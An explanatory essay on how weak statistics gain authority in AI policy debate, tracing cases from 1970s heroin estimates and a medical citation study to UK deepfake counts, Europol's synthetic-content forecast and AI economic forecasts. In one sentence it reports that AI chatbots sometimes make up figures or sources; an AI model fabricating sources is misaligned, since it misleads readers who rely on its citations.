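# How unreliable statistics enter AI policy arguments and why they persist

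## Numbers in policy arguments and what makes them unreliable

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on statistics. Governments, companies and campaigners cite figures for how much AI will add to an economy, how many jobs it will remove, what share of cyberattacks involve it and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Some of these figures rest on careful counting, but others began as a consultant's illustration or a weak survey. In 1971 Max Singer of the Hudson Institute, an American policy research organisation, used the term "mythical numbers" for figures that have no sound basis but are widely accepted and repeated because they are precise, useful and unchallenged.

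Singer was writing about heroin, and much of the later work on unreliable statistics deals with drugs, crime and war. In those fields, as in AI policy, officials badly want to know the size of something that people conceal, that nobody has defined well, or that has not happened yet.

### Why officials and advocates want numbers

Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professions turn to calculation when outsiders distrust them and they lack the standing to rely on their own judgement, rather than to imitate physics. Civil servants, unlike ministers, cannot cite an election to justify a decision, so they have to show that it was not arbitrary. Calculating by fixed rules helps them do this because, in principle, anyone else who followed the rules would reach the same answer. Porter (1996),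 in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance" because strangers can accept a result without knowing the person who produced it.

One of Porter's cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, according to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. A 1936 act then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. Electricity companies objected to power from public dams, and railways objected to public canals. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it sampled, how it predicted freight traffic and what interest rates it assumed. They won few of these disputes,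 but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend its own discretion.

A dispute between two government agencies caused worse trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal irrigation agency, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether flood control or irrigation would bring the greater benefit. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods, applied by academic economists, came to seem the only way to prevent another such fight.

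The political quarrel over the dam therefore continued, but over the assumptions behind the calculations. In an interview, Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, Porter defends rules that bind everyone because they stop officials from granting favours, and he does not conclude that governments should stop counting. The railways' hostility also helped, because it forced the Corps to spell out its methods. Mythical numbers have usually not been challenged by an opponent of this kind.

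Advocates also want numbers because they attract attention. *Sex, Drugs, and Body Counts* (2010), edited by the political scientists Peter Andreas and Kelly Greenhill, collects case studies of how governments, international bodies and campaigners produce and recycle figures on crime and conflict that nobody can easily check. Some of the figures are too high and some, such as casualty counts from Darfur, are too low. Andreas told WNYC Studios that the war in Bosnia was a striking example. In the early 1990s foreign governments and reporters kept asking the Bosnian government how many people had died, and at a press conference officials said 200,000 or 250,000. That range became widely accepted. Years after the war, painstaking work by a research centre in Sarajevo produced a figure about half as large; Brown Alumni Magazine's *Lies Damned Lies and Stats* (2010) puts it close to 100,000. Most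 people still remember the old range. Andreas thinks this is because anyone who questioned it seemed to be belittling the suffering, even though the legal definition of genocide depends on intent, not on the number of deaths.

Round numbers also spread more easily. The United Nations once valued the global drug trade at $500 billion a year and later at $400 billion. Andreas said officials had apparently rounded the lower figure up from $365 billion because $400 billion would play better in the media.

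### Singer's check on the heroin thefts

In 1971 people who discussed crime in New York City generally assumed that heroin addicts stole between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of property a year. Singer's essay, which The Arizona Skeptic (1992) reprinted in full, names the RAND research organisation and the US Attorney General among those who used such estimates. The usual reasoning went like this. The city had 100,000 addicts, and each spent an average of $30 a day on heroin:

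100,000 × $30 × 365 = about $1.1 billion a year.

Thieves who sell to dealers in stolen property get a quarter of the goods' value or less, so the addicts had to steal $4 billion to $5 billion worth. Singer redid the calculation with generous allowances for the time addicts spend in jail, perhaps a quarter of the total, for the share of their thefts that is cash, and for the many who pay for heroin by dealing or through prostitution. He still got around $1 billion.

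Singer then worked from total theft in the city, since addicts cannot steal more than all thieves combined. Nobody had a trustworthy figure for that total, so he estimated a rough upper limit from quantities he could bound.

| Kind of theft | Assumption | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 1% of $15 billion in retail sales | $150 million |
| Household burglary | One in five of 2.5 million homes, $200 each time | $100 million |
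| Mugging and robbery | One person in ten, or 800,000 people, $100 each time | $80 million |

(The reprint gives the last figure as $8 million, but the multiplication and Singer's total both require $80 million.) The sum is a little over $300 million, assuming addicts committed every shoplifting, household burglary and mugging in New York. Singer thought $250 million was a better estimate of the addicts' share, though it might still be too high. That is roughly a tenth of the commonly claimed figure and a quarter of the more cautious estimate of $1 billion.

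Singer's inputs are also guesses, as he says, and he invites readers to substitute their own. His argument holds up because the gap is so large. To defend even the $2 billion figure, someone would have to show that his ceiling was about six times too low, and his deliberately high assumptions leave little room for that. The original multiplication had no such margin, because overstating any one factor overstated the product by the same proportion. It also assumed that addicts paid cash for the average habit, although a Hudson Institute study had estimated that people who worked in the heroin trade used close to half the supply, which they received in return for their labour.

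Singer applied the same reasoning to the number of addicts. Less theft probably meant fewer people stealing to buy heroin, perhaps 70,000 rather than the 200,000 some people cited. Given what was known about the age, sex and race of addicts, a total of 200,000 would have meant that nearly one in three of the city's young Black men was an addict.

### Why nobody corrected the figures

Thirteen years later the numbers were still in circulation. In *The (Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, the economist Peter Reuter (1984) found that common estimates of the addict population implied that addicts committed more of certain property crimes than actually occurred. Reuter offered several reasons why such figures escape criticism. A large constituency wanted high numbers, but none wanted accurate ones, and scholars took no systematic interest in them. The most fundamental reason was that policy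 decisions rarely depended on the figures. Reuter could not identify a policy that would change if the marijuana market were worth $7 billion instead of $20 billion.

The claim that nothing depended on the numbers is the most doubtful part of this account. Reuter accepted that changes in the figures had led to pressure for more spending, and Edward Jay Epstein's *Agency of Fear* describes how Richard Nixon used such figures in June 1971, when he asked for emergency powers against a heroin epidemic. Official statistics showed 68,000 addicts in 1969, 315,000 in 1970 and 559,000 in 1971. The 1969 figure was the number of names that police forces and doctors had supplied to a federal register. The later figures came from applying a new formula to the same 1969 register.

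The formula borrowed a technique for counting fish. A biologist tags some fish, releases them and takes a second catch. If one fish in ten in that catch has a tag, the pond holds about ten times as many fish as the biologist tagged. Government statisticians found that only about one in five of the addicts reported in 1969 were reported again in 1970. After some refinements, they multiplied 68,088 by 4.626 and got an estimate of 315,000 addicts. The next year they revised the multiplier to 8.21 and got 559,000. But drug users do not mix at random as fish might, and how often they reappear in the reports depends on the police. In 1970 New York's police commissioner gave officers a day off for every narcotics arrest, and arrests rose by almost half.

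Epstein is hostile to the Nixon White House, but John Ingersoll, who ran the narcotics bureau at the time, agreed that there had been no drastic increase. Ingersoll thought the bureau had far undercounted addicts until 1969 and probably overcounted them afterwards. The apparent epidemic arose when officials compared a count from the old register, which was itself unreliable, with a calculated figure and treated the difference as growth.

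### Measurement, estimate, forecast and scenario

Four terms help prevent that kind of confusion. A measurement is a quantity someone has counted or recorded. An estimate is a quantity someone has inferred from partial data. A forecast is a statement about a future quantity. A scenario describes what would follow if stated assumptions held, with no claim that they will.

Figures about AI can be measurements, estimates, forecasts or scenarios. In a hypothetical country with 50,000 family doctors, a company sells an AI tool that writes up consultation notes. Researchers time 400 doctors before and after they start using it, and measure an average fall of 30 minutes per working day in the time spent on notes. A survey then suggests that 10,000 doctors use the tool. If they all save half an hour on each of 200 working days, the total is a million hours a year. This is an estimate, because nobody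 has timed the other 9,600. The health ministry forecasts that 20,000 doctors will use the tool in 2029 and save two million hours that year, which somebody can check in 2029. Finally, a consultancy calculates that the benefit would be £500 million a year if all 50,000 doctors used the tool, saved the same half hour and spent it on patients, with each hour worth £100. This is a scenario, and no observation could refute it, because the consultancy never said that those conditions would come about.

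Each of these numbers may be reasonable, but a headline that AI "saves the health service £500 million a year" is misleading because its present tense presents a scenario as a measurement. The timing study's results may also not apply to other doctors if the 400 who took part volunteered because they liked new software. This is selection bias, an error that arises when the cases counted differ systematically from the cases the claim is about.

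Even measured numbers can be unreliable, because every count depends on rules about what to record. Porter's *Our touching faith in numbers* gives the example of Covid-19. Registration rules differed between towns and between countries, offices recorded some deaths late because of weekends, and a government could lower its count of infections by testing fewer people.

### Unreliable, false, dishonest or merely wide

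An unreliable figure is poorly supported, but it may still turn out to be right. In the early 1950s a US Senate committee under Estes Kefauver put the annual take from gambling at $20 billion. Singer quotes a staff member's later explanation that one source had said $12 billion and another $30 billion, so the committee picked a number in between. The true figure might have been $20 billion, but the committee had no good reason to think so.

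A figure is false if better evidence contradicts it, as the Sarajevo research contradicted the wartime total for Bosnia. Giving a false figure is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and wants others to accept it. The Bosnian officials were under enormous pressure to supply a number and may have believed the one they gave. Most people who pass on a mythical number are sincere, including those at the respected bodies that give a weak figure authority by repeating it.

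An honest wide estimate shows in its form how much its makers do not know. IASE's *Statisticians React to the News*, a commentary on statistics in journalism, defends a report that "as many as" 35,000 unaccompanied minors would need care. The wording and the rounding both signal uncertainty, and readers still learn the scale of the problem. "35,102" would have implied a head count. The World Economic Forum's *How reliable are reported numbers?* (2014) points out that someone who sees an interest rate of 2.718% assumes that the true value lies between 2.717% and 2.719%.

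Formal statistics can mislead in the same way. The US government's household survey on drug use put the number of daily or near-daily heroin users in 2016 at 211,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 152,000 to 271,000. Reuter, Caulkins and Midgette believe the true number was closer to 2 million (*Heroin use cannot be measured adequately with a general population survey*, 2021). The interval covered only random variation in who was sampled, and did not account for people who refused to take part, lied about their drug use, or were in prison or sleeping rough. Even a wide range can miss the true value. Thefts by New York's addicts were put at "two to five billion dollars", but on Singer's evidence the true figure was well below that.

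### Five questions to ask of a figure

Asking the same few questions would have caught most of these errors, and those questions apply equally to alarming and reassuring figures.

1. What did someone actually count? Many names on Nixon's register of addicts belonged to people who had broken a drug law, some of them with marijuana.
2. Out of what total? Singer's whole method was to ask how much theft there was to share out. In the invented country, a million hours sounds like a great deal, but 50,000 doctors working eight hours a day put in 80 million hours a year.
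3. By what method? A large sample may conceal a tiny one. The household survey interviewed more than 330,000 people between 2011 and 2016, and 217 of them reported using heroin more than four days a week. In 2006 its estimate for older users nearly doubled, and two men accounted for almost half of the rise.
4. When? The figure of 559,000 addicts that the government gave for 1971 used data from 1969. A study of an AI product may describe a version that its maker has since replaced.
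5. Who gains if people believe the figure? The company that sells the note-taking tool does, and so does a minister who has just bought it.

The answer to the last question, who gains from a figure, cannot show that the figure is wrong. A firm with something to sell may have the best data available, and a disinterested body may publish a bad number. Reuter and colleagues think the household survey missed about nine in ten of the country's frequent heroin users. They attribute this to the survey's method and don't suggest that anybody wanted a low number. Knowing who gains is a reason to ask the other four questions more carefully.

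## How a weak figure gains authority as it is cited

A poorly supported figure can start in a company's marketing and end up in a government report without anyone gathering new evidence. The series of documents it passes through, from first to latest, is called a citation chain. Citation laundering occurs when a respected body repeats a weak figure and later writers cite that body as the source, which gives the figure more authority.

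Citation laundering is named after money laundering, in which criminals pass cash through a legitimate business to hide its origin, but it doesn't require any intent to hide the origin of a figure. A firm may publish a guess in good faith, a civil servant who needs a number for an opening paragraph may copy it, and a journalist may repeat it, reasonably assuming that ministries check what they publish. The claims that AI will add £400 billion to the British economy and that it drives 80% of ransomware attacks spread through chains of this kind.

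### Fabrication, second-hand citation and the Woozle effect

In citation laundering, the chain of citations starts with a real document, which a patient reader may be able to find. This differs from fabrication, where someone makes up the figure or a source for it, as AI chatbots sometimes do.

Writers can also cite honestly at second hand. If an article attributes an estimate to "DeepMedia, according to Reuters", readers know who made the estimate and where the article's author found it. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* deals with the less honest habit of learning about a work from an intermediary but citing only the original. This practice hides the intermediary, whereas citation laundering usually hides the original.

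The "Woozle effect" is named after a story in A. A. Milne's *Winnie-the-Pooh*. Pooh and Piglet follow the tracks of a "Woozle" around a clump of trees and find more tracks on every lap because they are following their own. Researchers use the term when people believe a claim because many publications repeat it, though those publications only cite one another. The effect often occurs together with laundering, which depends on who repeats a claim rather than how many times it is repeated, so repetition by one ministry may be enough.

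### Greenberg's map of a medical belief

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, charted how citation alone can build belief in a claim. He examined the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid, and that this protein, known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, then injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had presented this as likely or established.

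Greenberg searched a medical database and found 766 papers in English that might discuss the claim, of which 242 did. Greenberg extracted every relevant statement and the 675 citations attached to them, then classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. Greenberg also separated papers with original data on patients' muscle from reviews and from experiments on animals or cells. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

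Ten papers had original data on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same results. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, covered a total of 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data, or about 50 citations each, compared with about two each for the other six.

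The laboratory that produced the supportive papers also produced two of the critical ones. In one, its researchers reported that β amyloid came from invading immune cells in every inflammatory muscle disease they examined. In later work they cited other original data on β amyloid 104 times but never cited that result.

Review articles then spread the belief without adding evidence. Greenberg counted "citation paths", the routes a reader could follow through citations from one paper to another, and found 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. Four reviews from a single research group lay on 95% of the paths. These counts exaggerate the imbalance because a new citation to a well-connected review adds a path for every route that leads out of it, so paths multiply much faster than papers do. The split of 94% to 6% is a sounder measure.

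Another of Greenberg's findings applies directly to forecasts about AI. In one early paper, researchers suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. Later writers cited that paper for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg uses the term "citation transmutation" for turning a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. Of 37 citations supporting some version of the claim about timing, nine led to papers that contained nothing about timing.

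Applicants also used the belief to seek research funding. Greenberg requested 27 grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, apparently the most relevant ones. Eight of the nine contained biased or distorted citations, which applicants sometimes used directly to justify their research. Because the nine were not a random sample, they cannot show how common the problem is in grant applications generally.

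Greenberg showed that confidence in the claim about β amyloid was stronger than the evidence justified, though he didn't test whether the claim was true. In a simulation in which writers cited contrary data as readily as supportive data, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too. The study covers one claim, chosen by a specialist in the field, but *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar result for surgery to remove secondary tumours from the lungs. It maps the citations in 51 follow-up studies and reports a "frenzy of mutual citation" among believers in the operation. An article that questioned whether the operation works had received two citations.

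Most individual citations are better than this. *Telephone Games*, which traces the misattributed origins of a statistical measure used in psychology, mentions a check of 3,347 citing claims in 89 psychology articles. The checkers judged that 9.5% of the claims completely mischaracterised the work they cited. But if each of five successive citations in a chain had an independent 9.5% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.905⁵, or about 39%.

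### The spinach story and its correction

A correction can spread in the same way as the error. According to a popular story, spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point: chemists in the 1890s recorded ten times the true amount, and nobody noticed for decades. Ole Bjørn Rekdal, a Norwegian anthropologist, investigated the story in "Academic Urban Legends". The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing, reported his finding that the story contained as many mistakes and unsupported statements as the belief it was meant to correct. Many writers had taken it from an article by Terence Hamblin, who gave no documentation for it.

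The people who passed on the correction were right that spinach is not especially rich in iron. *Spinach in Blunderland*, by Mielewczik and Moll, calls the belief in iron-rich spinach one of the longest-standing myths in science. But the inflated early measurements may have had causes other than a misplaced decimal point, such as laboratory contamination or confusion between fresh and dried leaves. *The wrong old narrative* identifies a real decimal-point error in a 1939 article about peas and beans. It suggests that the food scientist Arnold Bender may have mixed up this error in memory with other oddities in the record and so started the spinach version in the 1970s.

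Numbers can also change as people copy them. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of how much of the world lichens cover to a 1987 publication that offered no evidence for it. They found the estimate in 76 academic articles and 37 times in popular media. Other works had cited those articles 4,125 times in total. Some writers gave no source, and others altered the number or its context.

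### Six changes to watch for

Figures about AI tend to change in six ways as they move along a chain. Later writers could change the consultancy's scenario for the hypothetical country's doctors, in which an AI note-taking tool brings a benefit of £500 million a year, as follows:

1. **The source disappears.** "Analysts" now put the benefit at £500 million.
2. **The hedge disappears.** Nobody mentions that every doctor would have to use the tool.
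3. **The definition widens.** A benefit of note-taking software becomes a benefit of "AI in medicine".
4. **The place changes.** A number for one country stands for a continent, or readers take a world total for a national one.
5. **The future becomes the past.** AI "saved" the money last year.
6. **A more respected name replaces the original one.** The figure is now "according to the health ministry".

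Each of these edits may look harmless, and an editor short of space would readily make several of them. The last one is the most damaging, because a reader who trusts the ministry has little reason to look for the other five.

### Eight million deepfakes

All six changes affected a figure for deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made or altered with AI. The figure appears on three UK government pages: the case study *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, the press release *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, and the case study *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*.

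| Date | The government's wording |
|---|---|
| About February 2025 | "a projected eight million will be shared in 2025" |
| 5 February 2026 | "8,000,000 deepfakes are estimated to have been shared" |
| 19 February 2026 | "around eight million deepfakes were shared" |

The figure appeared first as a forecast, then as an estimate on a 2026 page, and two weeks later as a fact on another. Neither page mentions a count made since the forecast, and none of the three documents names a source.

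All three compare the eight million with 500,000 in 2023. That number is also a forecast, and it appears in Ulmer and Tong's *Deepfaking it*, a Reuters story of 30 May 2023. DeepMedia, a company working on tools to detect synthetic media, estimated that about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes "will be shared" on social media worldwide that year. The estimate is a vendor figure, a statistic published by a firm that sells a remedy for the problem the statistic describes. *Written Testimony of Rijul Gupta* (Gupta, 2024), which DeepMedia's founder later gave to the US Senate, describes the threat and the firm's detection business but gives no count of deepfakes.

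The base figure also changed. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a research paper on detection software, states that 500,000 deepfakes "were shared" in 2023. DeepMedia had counted only video and voice, whereas the UK press release defines deepfakes as fake images, videos and audio. TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) gave a different figure for 2023, at least 95,820 deepfake videos online. The two figures may differ because DeepMedia included voice clips, but nobody has said how many of its 500,000 were voice clips.

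The first person to publish the eight million has not been identified, but there is a strong hint about how they got it. Sensity, another detection company, found in 2020 that the number of deepfake videos was doubling every six months, as Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) reported. By March 2024 Air101 (2024), an aviation website, was attributing the same rate of growth to "recent data". Two years contain four periods of six months:

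500,000 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8,000,000.

Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape*, a paper from a firm that sells detection tools, makes the same connection. It starts with DeepMedia's 500,000 and describes eight million by 2025 as "consistent with deepfakes doubling every six months". The match is exact, which suggests that somebody reached eight million by multiplying rather than counting. This isn't proof, because a real count of 7.9 million would round to the same number and Proofly may have noticed the match afterwards. If the figure was extrapolated, whoever produced it assumed that a growth rate observed in 2020 still held five years later.

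Once the government had published the figure, others could cite the government as its source. The European Parliament briefing *Children and deepfakes* repeated the projection. It also called for "the tools and methods needed" to tackle the threat "at the required scale and pace". That wording appears almost word for word in the first UK case study, so it probably came from there. In *1,500% Surge in Deepfakes*, Ben Colman, who runs the detection company Reality Defender, described the case study as a "recent UK government study". The financial news site The Paypers attributed the 2026 version to "government figures".

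Newspapers and trade sites introduced further changes. "Around eight million" became "more than eight million" in West Midlands News' *UK leads global fight against deepfake threat*. Identity Week misread the comparison and reported "an increase of 500,000 from 2023". DeepMedia's base figure was for the whole world, but The London Weekly gives the figure soon after describing deepfakes as a growing threat "across the UK". The article never claims that all eight million were shared in Britain, but a reader could easily think so. The government's own press release could mislead readers in the same way, because the sentence after the figure begins "Every person in the UK".

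The citations even became circular. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies deepfakes, cited the cybersecurity firm DeepStrike for the rise to eight million deepfakes, "with annual growth nearing 900%" (Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*). That growth rate does not match the rise. Growth of 900% a year is a tenfold increase each year, which would have turned 500,000 deepfakes in 2023 into 50 million by 2025. Reaching eight million took a sixteenfold increase over two years, which is fourfold a year, or 300% annual growth.

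In *Deepfake Statistics 2026*, a page updated in November 2026, Khalil (2025) explains that DeepStrike had only reported the estimate and that "the source is the UK government", and also corrects the growth rate. A reader who traces the figure from a professor's article therefore reaches a security firm, then a government press release that gives no source. Bright Defense's *Deepfake Statistics* instead credits both numbers to "DeepMedia via Reuters", although the Reuters story contains only the 500,000 figure.

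None of this shows that eight million is too high. Colman considers it small compared with what Reality Defender observes. Khalil cites a dataset that links 3.46 million synthetic files to 821 attacks in the first half of 2026, though one high-volume tool accounts for much of the total. The true number for 2025 may have been far above eight million if every file counts as a deepfake, or far below it if only separate attacks count. The government has not said which it means. Its case for testing detection tools would be much the same either way, and as Reuter found with drug statistics, people seldom check a number when no decision depends on it.

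### Ninety per cent of online content

Another weak figure gained authority through Europol, the European Union's police agency. In its 2022 report on deepfakes, Europol wrote that "experts estimate" that as much as 90% of online content may be synthetic by 2026, but the footnote cites only one source, the commentator Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. Journalists and companies have since quoted the forecast as Europol's own.

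Schick has advised Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video, and Synthesia's chief executive has recalled a similar prediction. The number may therefore have begun as a vendor's hope for its own market. But nobody has shown that Schick took it from Synthesia, and two people in the same business could have made similar forecasts independently.

The forecast that "as much as 90%" of online content "may" be synthetic is hard to check because almost any result would be compatible with it. Europol defined synthetic media as media generated or manipulated using AI, which could include every photograph a phone has automatically sharpened. "Online content" might mean web pages, files, or the time people spend looking at them. Europol also noted that people make most synthetic media for harmless purposes such as games, but a reader who sees the number in a report about crime could easily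 miss that and conclude that nine-tenths of the internet will soon be fake.

The available counts are much narrower in scope than the forecast. In October 2025 Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public archive of web pages. The detector classified roughly half of the most recent articles as mainly AI-written. That share is large enough to take the forecast seriously, but it is well short of 90%.

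Detectors make mistakes in both directions, and they are likely to miss AI-written text that a person has edited. But the errors would have to be very large to explain the difference between 50% and 90%. If 90% of the articles were AI-written and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would have to miss 45% of the AI-written ones to produce a result of 50%. Graphite's result is therefore reasonable evidence that the AI-written share of articles was below 90% in 2025. It is not enough to judge the forecast for all online content, because it left out video, images, music and social media posts.

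### Open models and bioterrorism

Citation chains also appear in the work of researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published a paper arguing that some highly capable AI models may be too dangerous to release as open models, which anyone can download, run and modify, partly because they could help with biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) followed every citation in the paper that was relevant to that danger.

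The review looked for evidence that a language model gives people information they could not easily get from a search engine or a textbook. It also looked for evidence that a lack of information is what stops people from making such weapons, since the main obstacle might be practical. Without evidence on both points, it is hard to tell how much risk a chatbot adds by answering dangerous questions.

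1a3orn found that the citations led to little evidence. Some pointed to statements by the AI company Anthropic, whose staff judged that the effect was probably small but growing relatively fast. The company had not published the data behind that judgement. Other citations led to an overview paper that described the risks as "still largely speculative", and to an exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots. The overview paper also cited the student exercise, as did other organisations. Several apparently separate sources therefore rested largely on one experiment.

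That experiment had no control group of students looking for the same information with a search engine, so the results cannot show whether the chatbots made a difference. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, nevertheless cited the exercise in a passage that begins with the prediction that AI "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". A second study, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing, also lacked a control group. One of its authors later agreed that it did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts.

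Several critics replied that 1a3orn had misdescribed the policy paper. The review introduces it as an argument for banning powerful open models, but the paper said developers should assess the risks and be willing not to release a model if the risks outweigh the benefits. A footnote added that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn had dropped a hedge, which was the fault the review was criticising. The review also treated the paper as representative on the grounds that AI policy specialists had praised it. One commenter pointed out that all four of those specialists had helped to write it. A co-author added that none of the four had called the paper good or thoughtful, but accepted that the criticism of the evidence on biological risk was valid.

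1a3orn conceded that the review should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. The concession was only partial, because the policy paper had cited the uncontrolled studies to support recommendations for action soon.

An employee of SecureBio, where some of the experiment's authors worked, argued that specialists often have evidence that would be dangerous to publish. That is plausible in this field, but, as the employee acknowledged, it means outsiders cannot tell a well-founded private judgement from a mistaken one. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants a law based on secret evidence should make the rest of their reasoning unusually easy to check and pay people who disagree to test it.

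The review also suggested that funding had shaped the research, because the charity Open Philanthropy had supported many of the organisations in the chain. Shared funding is a reason to scrutinise the work, but it does not show that anyone dictated a conclusion. One commenter who had worked for 18 months at an organisation with the same funder could recall only one project that the charity had requested. The missing control group is a much stronger objection, and it applies regardless of who funded the research.

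Later researchers supplied some of the missing comparisons. RAND reported in January 2024 that access to a language model made no statistically significant difference to the plans its test teams produced, which supported 1a3orn's doubts about the models of the time. But models improved quickly, and by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its earlier, more reassuring assessment. Two months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that the models then available already raised the danger.

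It is still hard to infer the size of the risk from a model's abilities. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the institute that published the 2023 policy paper, discusses how to do so. Transformer's 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the related point that much depends on whom the tools help most. The warning about future models has stronger support now than it had in 2023, but none of that support comes from the student exercise, which still cannot show what a chatbot adds to a search engine.

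## Forecasts of AI's economic benefits

For almost two years, ministers and government agencies used an estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. The figure came from a 2023 report that Google commissioned from the consultancy Public First, according to parliamentary records. A minister later gave Parliament the government's own central estimate, which was £120 billion.

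Consultancies and academic economists often build such forecasts by estimating what share of an economy's work AI could help with, how much it would help and how many firms would use it. They multiply these estimates and scale the result to the size of the economy. The method is respectable, but multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors, as in the calculation of thefts by New York's heroin addicts.

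### From a list of tasks to a GDP figure

BCG estimated what AI could add to the British economy between 2026 and 2036. Its *AI Productivity Model Methodology* sets out the steps more fully than most forecasts do.

1. BCG began with exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or speed up (which is not the share of jobs that will be lost). It took scores for each occupation from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, and matched them to British employment in 19 sectors.
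2. It then estimated how much more a worker produces with AI, using published trials and its own client work. Where it had no strong evidence for a sector it used 15%, the average of 15 results that ran from 2.5% to 45.9%.
3. For adoption, it assumed that the share of firms making serious use of AI would rise from 8% to about 76%, following the path that internet use once took.
4. Finally it multiplied the three numbers for each sector, combined the sectors according to their size, and converted the result into pounds.

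Suppose that AI can help with a quarter of all work. With BCG's 15% gain, its 68-point rise in adoption and British output of £2,568 billion in 2024, the sum is:

25% × 15% × 68% = 2.55% more output from the same labour and equipment

2.55% ÷ 0.57 = about 4.5% more output per worker

4.5% × £2,568 billion = about £115 billion a year.

The 0.57 is labour's share of income in work exposed to AI. Dividing by it accounts for the extra equipment that firms tend to buy as they become more productive.

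The £115 billion is the yearly gain in 2036. On BCG's adoption curve, only about 31% of that gain, or £36 billion, would have arrived by 2030. The yearly gains from 2027 to 2036 add up to nearly £590 billion. A press officer could therefore quote £36 billion, £115 billion or £590 billion from the same assumptions.

BCG's three scenarios give cumulative gains of £400 billion to £1 trillion over ten years. The lower end happens to match Public First's well-known figure, but Public First meant a far larger gain. In *Unlocking the £200 Billion AI Opportunity* (Stanton, 2025), the firm described its figure as "up to £400 billion in annual economic growth". On BCG's curve, a cumulative £400 billion works out at roughly £80 billion a year by 2036, and less than £25 billion in 2030.

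### Where the total gets bigger

These forecasts rely heavily on the phrase "up to". When a single study gave BCG a range of productivity gains, BCG used the upper limit, and it presented its overall forecast as a "£1 trillion" opportunity, which is the top of its range. An "up to" forecast, like Europol's "as much as 90%", is almost impossible to refute.

Forecasters also usually report gross gains, which leave out what AI costs or displaces, such as software licences, retraining and firms that go out of business. Two trade publications pointed this out about the £400 billion estimate as soon as it appeared. IET's *AI could boost the British economy by £400bn by 2030, Google says* noted that the estimate took no account of jobs and businesses that might disappear in the transition, and Bdaily's *Artificial intelligence to boost UK economy by £400bn* (2023) included a similar warning. BCG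 treats every hour saved as an hour of extra output. The £500 million scenario for family doctors rested on the same assumption, which leaves no time for doctors to correct the software's notes or go home earlier.

The forecast gain also depends on the baseline. BCG's 8% starting point counts only firms that process data with machine learning. The same official survey found that about 35% of firms used AI of any kind. Starting BCG's curve from 35% would leave less adoption still to come and cut the yearly gain in 2036 by about a fifth. BCG argues that the narrow definition better reflects the kind of use that raises productivity, which is reasonable, but a critic could defend the broader one.

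Some of BCG's other choices lower the total, such as its assumption that AI never gets better than it is now. BCG also states that the model "is not a GDP forecast". In this report's terms, it is a scenario that describes what Britain would gain if firms adopted AI as fast as they adopted the internet and their workers did as well as the people in the trials.

### How Public First reached £400 billion

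Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) is mostly about products such as Search and Maps. The AI forecast is a small part of it, and six bullet points near the end explain the method.

The consultancy started with O*NET, an American database that lists about 17,000 work tasks across roughly 800 occupations. Staff had a large language model judge how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. They weighted the tasks by importance and frequency, grouped the results using American employment and wages, and matched each occupation to its British equivalent. Based on earlier technologies, they assumed that the full effect on the economy would take 10 to 20 years to appear.

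A language model thus supplied the central input, and the outline mentions no human check of its ratings. Public First did not publish the share of tasks that passed the test, the gain it assumed for each one, or how many firms would be using AI in 2030, so nobody else can reproduce the £400 billion figure. The timing is also hard to follow. Ten to 20 years from 2023 is 2033 to 2043, so the gain in 2030 should be only part of the eventual total, yet £400 billion already equals nearly 16% of Britain's GDP in 2024.

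KPMG's *Productivity boost from Generative AI could add £31 billion of GDP* (2023), published a month earlier, used the same database but reached a very different result. KPMG estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could perform about 2.5% of the tasks in the British economy. That would raise productivity by 1.2%, a gain worth £31 billion a year. KPMG expected about 60% of occupations to see almost no effect.

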